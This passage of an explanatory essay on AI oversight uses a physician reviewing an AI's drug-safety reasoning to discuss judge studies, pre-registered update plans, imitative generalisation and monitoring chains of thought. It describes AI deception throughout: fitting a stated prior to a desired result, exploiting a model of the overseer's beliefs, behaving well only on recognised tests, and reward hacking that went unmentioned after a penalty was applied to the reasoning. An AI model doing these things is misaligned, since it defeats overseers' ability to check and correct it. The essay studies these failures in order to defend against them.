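Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as they became more capable. They tested models available by early 2025, so the trend may have changed. If it continues, a developer who replaces human overseers with AI systems will lose some of the disagreement that makes errors visible. If an AI and its AI judge both assume that the laboratory is reliable, neither will check whether the laboratory swapped the labels, but a physician with a different prior might. The same study found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's annotations learned more when the two models were less alike.

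Carro and colleagues saw the same problem in groups of AI judges. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy slipped from 50.9% to 48.1%. Groups of seven drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference.

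Individual AI judges mostly did not benefit from debate. Of eight models that judged without any assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The results with assigned beliefs are a poor guide to how AI judges treat real priors, because the instructions asked the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may only have been following the first of these instructions.

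### Right verdicts and sound updating

When these experiments measured accuracy, they scored judges on whether they correctly answered questions whose answers the researchers already knew. A judge can answer correctly without assessing anyone's reasoning. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an influential earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They suggest that people may have answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would produce the same result. Debaters and consultants who are assigned a side give the judge even less to assess, because they argue for that side whatever the evidence shows.

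None of the researchers asked judges to tell sound updating from unsound. They scored judges on whether their conclusions were true, so a judge who accepts the verdict of an AI that overreacts to evidence is marked correct if the verdict happens to be right, and a judge who recognises a sound update and adopts its conclusion is marked wrong if that conclusion is false.

To measure the skill an overseer needs, researchers would have to show judges sound and unsound updates, with a prior and signal model that the researchers had set, and ask whether the AI had changed its belief by the right amount. They would also need judges who started from a different prior than the AI, since those judges are the most likely to mistake an unwelcome conclusion for a bad update.

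## What an oversight protocol would need

Researchers who test judges can choose the AI's prior and signal model themselves, but an overseer in the field has to get both from the AI before it can fit them to a conclusion. Each check in the procedure below comes from work already described, but nobody has tested the combination.

Suppose the drug is already on sale and the physician has to decide whether to withdraw it. She would withdraw it if the probability of liver damage were above 25%, which is the right threshold if leaving a harmful drug on sale is three times as bad as withdrawing a harmless one. As before, she starts at 10% and the AI at 50%.

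### Before anyone opens the result

The physician and the AI first agree on what "harmful" covers and which results the laboratory could report. Otherwise, they may agree about every piece of evidence and still get very different likelihood ratios, as they did when three of ten animals fell ill.

The AI then writes down its prior of 50%, its signal model of 0.8 and 0.2, and what it will believe after each result: 80% if positive, 20% if negative. The laboratory keeps the result sealed until the AI has finished. Otherwise, an AI that wanted to report 90% could read the positive result and then claim a prior of 69%, which would make 90% the correct answer. The physician should write down her own prior and threshold too, since she could just as easily adjust them to keep a drug she likes.

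The overseer can check with a pocket calculator that the planned beliefs follow from the stated prior and signal model and pass the coherence test. Without this check, an error in the plan would look like an unusual but legitimate signal model.

### After the result

If the test comes back positive and the AI reports 80%, it has kept to its plan. But the physician has seen the AI follow only half of the plan. An AI that said it would go down to 20% after a negative result might have stayed at 50%. She can find out by giving fresh copies of the AI a made-up negative result. Some of the copies should be ones that haven't written a plan, because a system that has just written "80%" may repeat it. The method relies on the copies being unable to tell a made-up result from a real one.

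A full safety review contains many updates, and she can't check them all this way. *The Ineliminable Anchor*, an analysis of how people can keep autonomous AI systems to their goals by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives a rule for spacing checks that also suits a chain of updates. If each step is correct with probability at least $p$, given that the earlier ones were, then $L$ steps in a row are all correct with probability at least $p^L$. To keep that figure above a target $\tau$, the longest permissible run is

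$$L = \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p}$$

rounded down. With steps that are 95% reliable and a target of 50%, the overseer can leave 13 steps between checks. With a target of 90%, she can leave only two.

The protocol so far would pass an AI with an absurd signal model. To check the model, the laboratory runs the same test on stored samples from 50 drugs known to be harmful and 50 known to be harmless. Suppose 40 of the harmful drugs and 10 of the harmless ones come back positive. The likelihood ratio is then 4, as the AI said. With so few drugs, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 7.1. The physician needs a ratio of at least 3 to get from 10% to 25%. Her best estimate is high enough, but the laboratory would need about 200 drugs of each kind, with the same rates of positive results, to raise the bottom of the interval to 3. The old drugs must also resemble the new one in the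 kind of damage they cause.

The physician now recomputes from her own prior and gets 31%, as before. If she skipped this step, she might accept the AI's 80% and so adopt its prior along with its reading of the test. Or she might dismiss the AI because 80% sounds ridiculous to someone who started at 10%. To check her result, she can put the AI's 80% through the conversion formula, which should also give 31%.

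The protocol would need a separate question about the gap between the priors. Moving from the physician's 10% to the AI's 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, more than twice that of the liver test. If the AI's 50% rests on what happened to animals given a related molecule, the AI can present those results, and the physician can examine them as she examined the test, taking care not to count again anything her 10% already included. If the AI has no evidence to present, she has little reason to move towards its prior.

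### How far the decision depends on the prior

The physician and the AI are still 49 percentage points apart, but both are above 25%, so both would withdraw the drug. She can work out which priors lead to that decision by running Bayes' rule backwards:

$$\text{break-even prior odds} = \frac{\text{threshold odds}}{\text{likelihood ratio}} = \frac{1/3}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$$

Odds of 1 to 12 are a probability of 1 in 13, or about 7.7%. After a positive test, anyone whose prior was above that should withdraw the drug. A negative test has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, so the break-even prior is about 57%.

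| Prior probability of harm | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.7% | Keep | Keep |
| 7.7% to 57% | Withdraw | Keep |
| Above 57% | Withdraw | Withdraw |

The physician and the AI both fall in the middle row, so they could have known before the test that they would agree on what to do, whatever the result. A colleague who started at 5% would reach only 17% after a positive test and would keep the drug. A second positive result would lower the break-even prior to about 2% and change the colleague's decision, provided the second test's errors were independent of the first's. If the same contaminated reagent could spoil both tests, the second result would add much less.

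Agreement of this kind depends on the stakes. If the two possible mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the break-even prior would be 20%. The AI would then withdraw the drug and the physician would keep it. Checking the AI's arithmetic would not resolve their disagreement, so they would need more evidence or a rule about who decides.

Someone also has to choose the range of priors for which the decision must hold. If it includes every prior from 0% to 100%, no test result will be enough to settle the decision. If the physician chooses the range after seeing the result, she can make almost any decision look robust. It seems best to set the range before the test, using the track records of comparable drugs and the opinions of people whose judgement she takes seriously.

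When the evidence bears differently on different kinds of harm, the range has to cover those kinds too. In the animal experiment, the likelihood ratio ran from 0.004 to 1.33 depending on how one divided "harmful" between a high and a low rate of illness. The physician, starting at 10%, would end up at no more than 13% and would keep the drug however "harmful" was divided. The AI, starting at 50%, could end up anywhere from 0.4% to 57%, so its decision depends entirely on the division.

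An overseer who knows the break-even point can also judge how much a warning should count. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is dangerous. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is dangerous, so she expects a gain of 49 and would allow it. The robot could ask her to step in, which would lower the payoff by 100. But she wouldn't treat the request as evidence of danger and would approve the grab anyway, so the robot doesn't ask, and the accident happens.

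The operator would have stopped the grab at any probability of danger above 34%. A request would have raised her estimate to that threshold even if a robot facing a dangerous shelf were only 1.2 times as likely to make it as one facing a sound shelf. Tong assumes that the operator and the robot share a prior, so this failure can happen without a disagreement. When an overseer's prior is that close to the threshold, it is a mistake to let it override a weak warning.

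### The verdicts

Once the physician has done all this, she still has to say what she has learned about the AI. In some cases the conclusion is clear.

| What she finds | Verdict on the AI's updating |
|---|---|
| Planned 80%, reported 80%, past cases support 0.8 and 0.2 | Sound |
| Planned 80%, reported 90%, no information outside the plan | Unsound |
| Used 0.9 and 0.1, planned and reported 90%, past cases suggest 0.8 and 0.2 | Sound, but signal model disputed |
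| Planned 80%, reported 90%, laboratory added a note about the reagent | Not decidable yet |
| Reported 90%, no plan | Not decidable yet |

A dispute over the signal model is a reason to test more known samples, but it may not affect the decision. The physician would reach a probability of 50% using the AI's likelihood ratio of 9 and 31% using the ratio of 4 from past cases, and she would withdraw the drug at either probability.

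Bringing in more reviewers when a case is "not decidable" would often be useless. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of an AI system that may drift from its goal leave exactly the same record, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only that record can judge both correctly. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. They compare the problem to checking a bibliography, where an invented reference can look exactly like a real one and only a search of the literature will tell them apart.

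The same argument applies to updating. A record that contains only a positive test and a report of 90% could come from an AI that updates correctly or from one that overreacts, and twenty reviewers could not tell which any better than one could. They would need information from outside the record, such as a plan the AI wrote before the test or its answers to other results. In the reagent case, the physician could ask fresh copies of the AI to plan for both the note and a positive result, then show them both.

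If past cases support a likelihood ratio of 4, the overseer can withdraw the drug based on her own calculation, without first judging whether the AI reasoned well. That judgment matters more for the next question, when she may have no test of her own and want to rely on the AI.

### Having the AI reason from the overseer's prior

The procedure lets the AI keep its prior and corrects for the difference between that prior and the overseer's. Paul Christiano has instead proposed removing the difference by having machine learning systems draw their conclusions from a human prior. Barnes explains a simplified version of this idea in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

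Barnes's example is a system that learns to recognise dog breeds from labelled photographs. All the huskies in the training photographs are on snow, but some that it will see later are on grass. Two rules fit the training photographs equally well. The first is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the second is that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. A neural network may well learn the second rule. People find the first far more plausible, and the method uses that judgement to choose between them.

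It searches for a set of written instructions, $z$, with the highest score on

$$\log \text{prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, z)$$

The first term is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any labels. The sum covers every training photograph $x$ and its label $y$, and measures how probable a person following the instructions would find the correct labels. Since nobody could make all these judgements by hand, models learn to imitate them. People then use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate those labels. People therefore make the step from snow to grass, and the models only have to copy human judgements on the kind of material they were trained on.

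For the liver test, the instructions might state only "the drug is harmful" or "the drug is harmless". With the physician's prior, their scores are the logarithms of 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8) and 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2), the same two products as in her original calculation. The method would choose "harmless", which leaves out the 31% probability of harm. The instructions can include this information by stating a probability for each hypothesis. Barnes shows that with a suitable change to the prior term, the method then gives exactly what a Bayesian with the human's prior would conclude from all the data.

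This is attractive because much of what looks like an AI's prior is a summary of its training data. If the AI's 50% comes from animal studies, those studies enter the sum as evidence, and the physician updates their prior on them. If it comes from a quirk in how neural networks learn, it is left out of the sum.

The instructions are hard to write. Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and lists several obstacles. Searching through possible long texts is slow, because the usual way of training a network, by making small adjustments that improve its score, doesn't work on words. A text that held everything a large model knows would be too long for anyone to read, so people would need help from other AI systems, perhaps through debate. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. People recognise dogs without being able to say how, and it is even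 less clear how to explain protein folding to someone who has to apply the explanation.

Alternatively, $z$ could be a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears. A person could then use the network without understanding every calculation in it. But a note mislabelling the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photographs as well as a correct one. Someone would have to notice that ears, tail and coat contribute nothing to the detector, so this approach relies heavily on people's judgement of what a plausible network looks like.

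Even if the method worked, any faults in the human prior would carry over to its conclusions. Someone who gave zero probability to the drug being harmful would still give it zero after any amount of data. A model that imitates people on almost every question but gives a disastrous answer to one in a million would also probably pass any check on a sample of its answers. The method replaces the original AI's conclusions with ones that start from a prior the overseer knows, so it doesn't test whether the original AI updates soundly.

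### Modelling what the evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) tries to interpret human feedback in light of the human's beliefs, without changing those beliefs. Its main example is an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of it. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it had grasped it, so the evaluators approved the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known that the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp, they could have treated the approval as approval of grasping.

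In the formal version, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as "the hand holds the ball", and values each one to some degree:

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_i \text{believed strength of feature}_i \times \text{value of feature}_i$$

Developers who know the feedback and the beliefs can try to solve for the values, but they may not get a unique answer. Suppose the physician rates the AI's reports and cares about correctness and clarity. If she always believes that a report is as correct as it is clear, a rating of 10 could mean that she values only correctness, only clarity or some of each. Her ratings of reports that she considers correct but badly written would distinguish these possibilities. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the cases vary in enough ways to cover every combination of features that can occur.

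The same idea can keep an AI from mistaking a difference in priors for a difference in values. Suppose the physician keeps the drug on sale after a positive test. If the AI assumed that she shared its 80% probability that the drug is harmful, it would infer that she considers withdrawing a harmless drug at least four times as bad as leaving a harmful one on sale. If it knew that her probability was 31%, it could infer only that she considers it at least four-ninths as bad, a much more ordinary attitude.

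Lang and Forré accept that nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features a person thinks in, so they use a belief model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. A covering model can replace the true one if its beliefs vary enough. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems. The work is theoretical, and this last proposal is preliminary.

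Giving an AI an accurate model of its overseer's beliefs is also dangerous. The model helps an honest AI interpret her feedback, but a dishonest one could use it to work out which errors she will miss. When debaters could choose their side, a description of the judge often made them switch to the judge's side. An overseer who uses this method would do better to keep the belief model in a separate system that interprets her feedback, hidden from the AI she is checking.

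### Is the stated reasoning the reasoning used?

All the checks on the AI's plan share a weakness, which is that an AI can produce coherent numbers by arithmetic but reach its conclusions in some other way. It might favour withdrawing the drug because the question resembles others in which withdrawal was right, then write down a prior and signal model that support withdrawal.

The physician can change the stated figures to test whether the AI's conclusion depends on them. She tells one copy of the AI that the test is positive for 60% of harmful drugs and 30% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so an AI that starts at 50% should end at 67%. She asks another copy to assume a prior of 10%, which should give 31% with the original test. If both copies still report 80%, they aren't using the figures in the plan to reach their answers.

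If the AI's answers followed its stated rule for every possible input, how it calculated them would hardly matter for sound updating. But the physician can try only a few inputs, and an AI that recognised them as tests could follow the rule only on those. Anyone who tests a strategic forecaster from the outside has the same problem. Knowing how the AI reasons would give the physician some grounds for trusting it on inputs she hasn't tried.

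Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs of an intention to misbehave. It describes such monitoring as promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and warns that developers could easily destroy its value in how they train their models.

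*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of the run, words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

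An overseer who judged by the written reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their typical features, hacks that the reasoning didn't mention became about four times as common. This was one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. It is fairly clear, though, that the penalty's effect on the reasoning was the cause, because in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

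The result applies to the drug protocol. A developer might train an AI on the protocol by penalizing every incoherent plan. The AI could then learn to write coherent plans without updating any better, and the physician would lose one of her best ways of detecting the problem. It would be safer to use the plans only for inspection and to train the AI on the accuracy of its forecasts. Even then, a developer who keeps discarding models whose plans fail will gradually select for plans that pass.

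Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do the liver calculation silently does not need to write it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

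That leaves the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that translates these numbers into ordinary text. In principle, such a tool could show the physician that an AI had already settled on withdrawing the drug when it read the test result. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

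For now, the physician could treat a suspicious translation as a reason to rerun the test with fresh copies and altered figures. An unsuspicious translation should count for much less, because she doesn't know how often the tool would miss an AI that had decided in advance. She could estimate that rate by having developers train some models to decide first and justify afterwards, then counting how many the tool misses. As with the liver test, she would still have to judge whether the known cases resemble the one in front of her.
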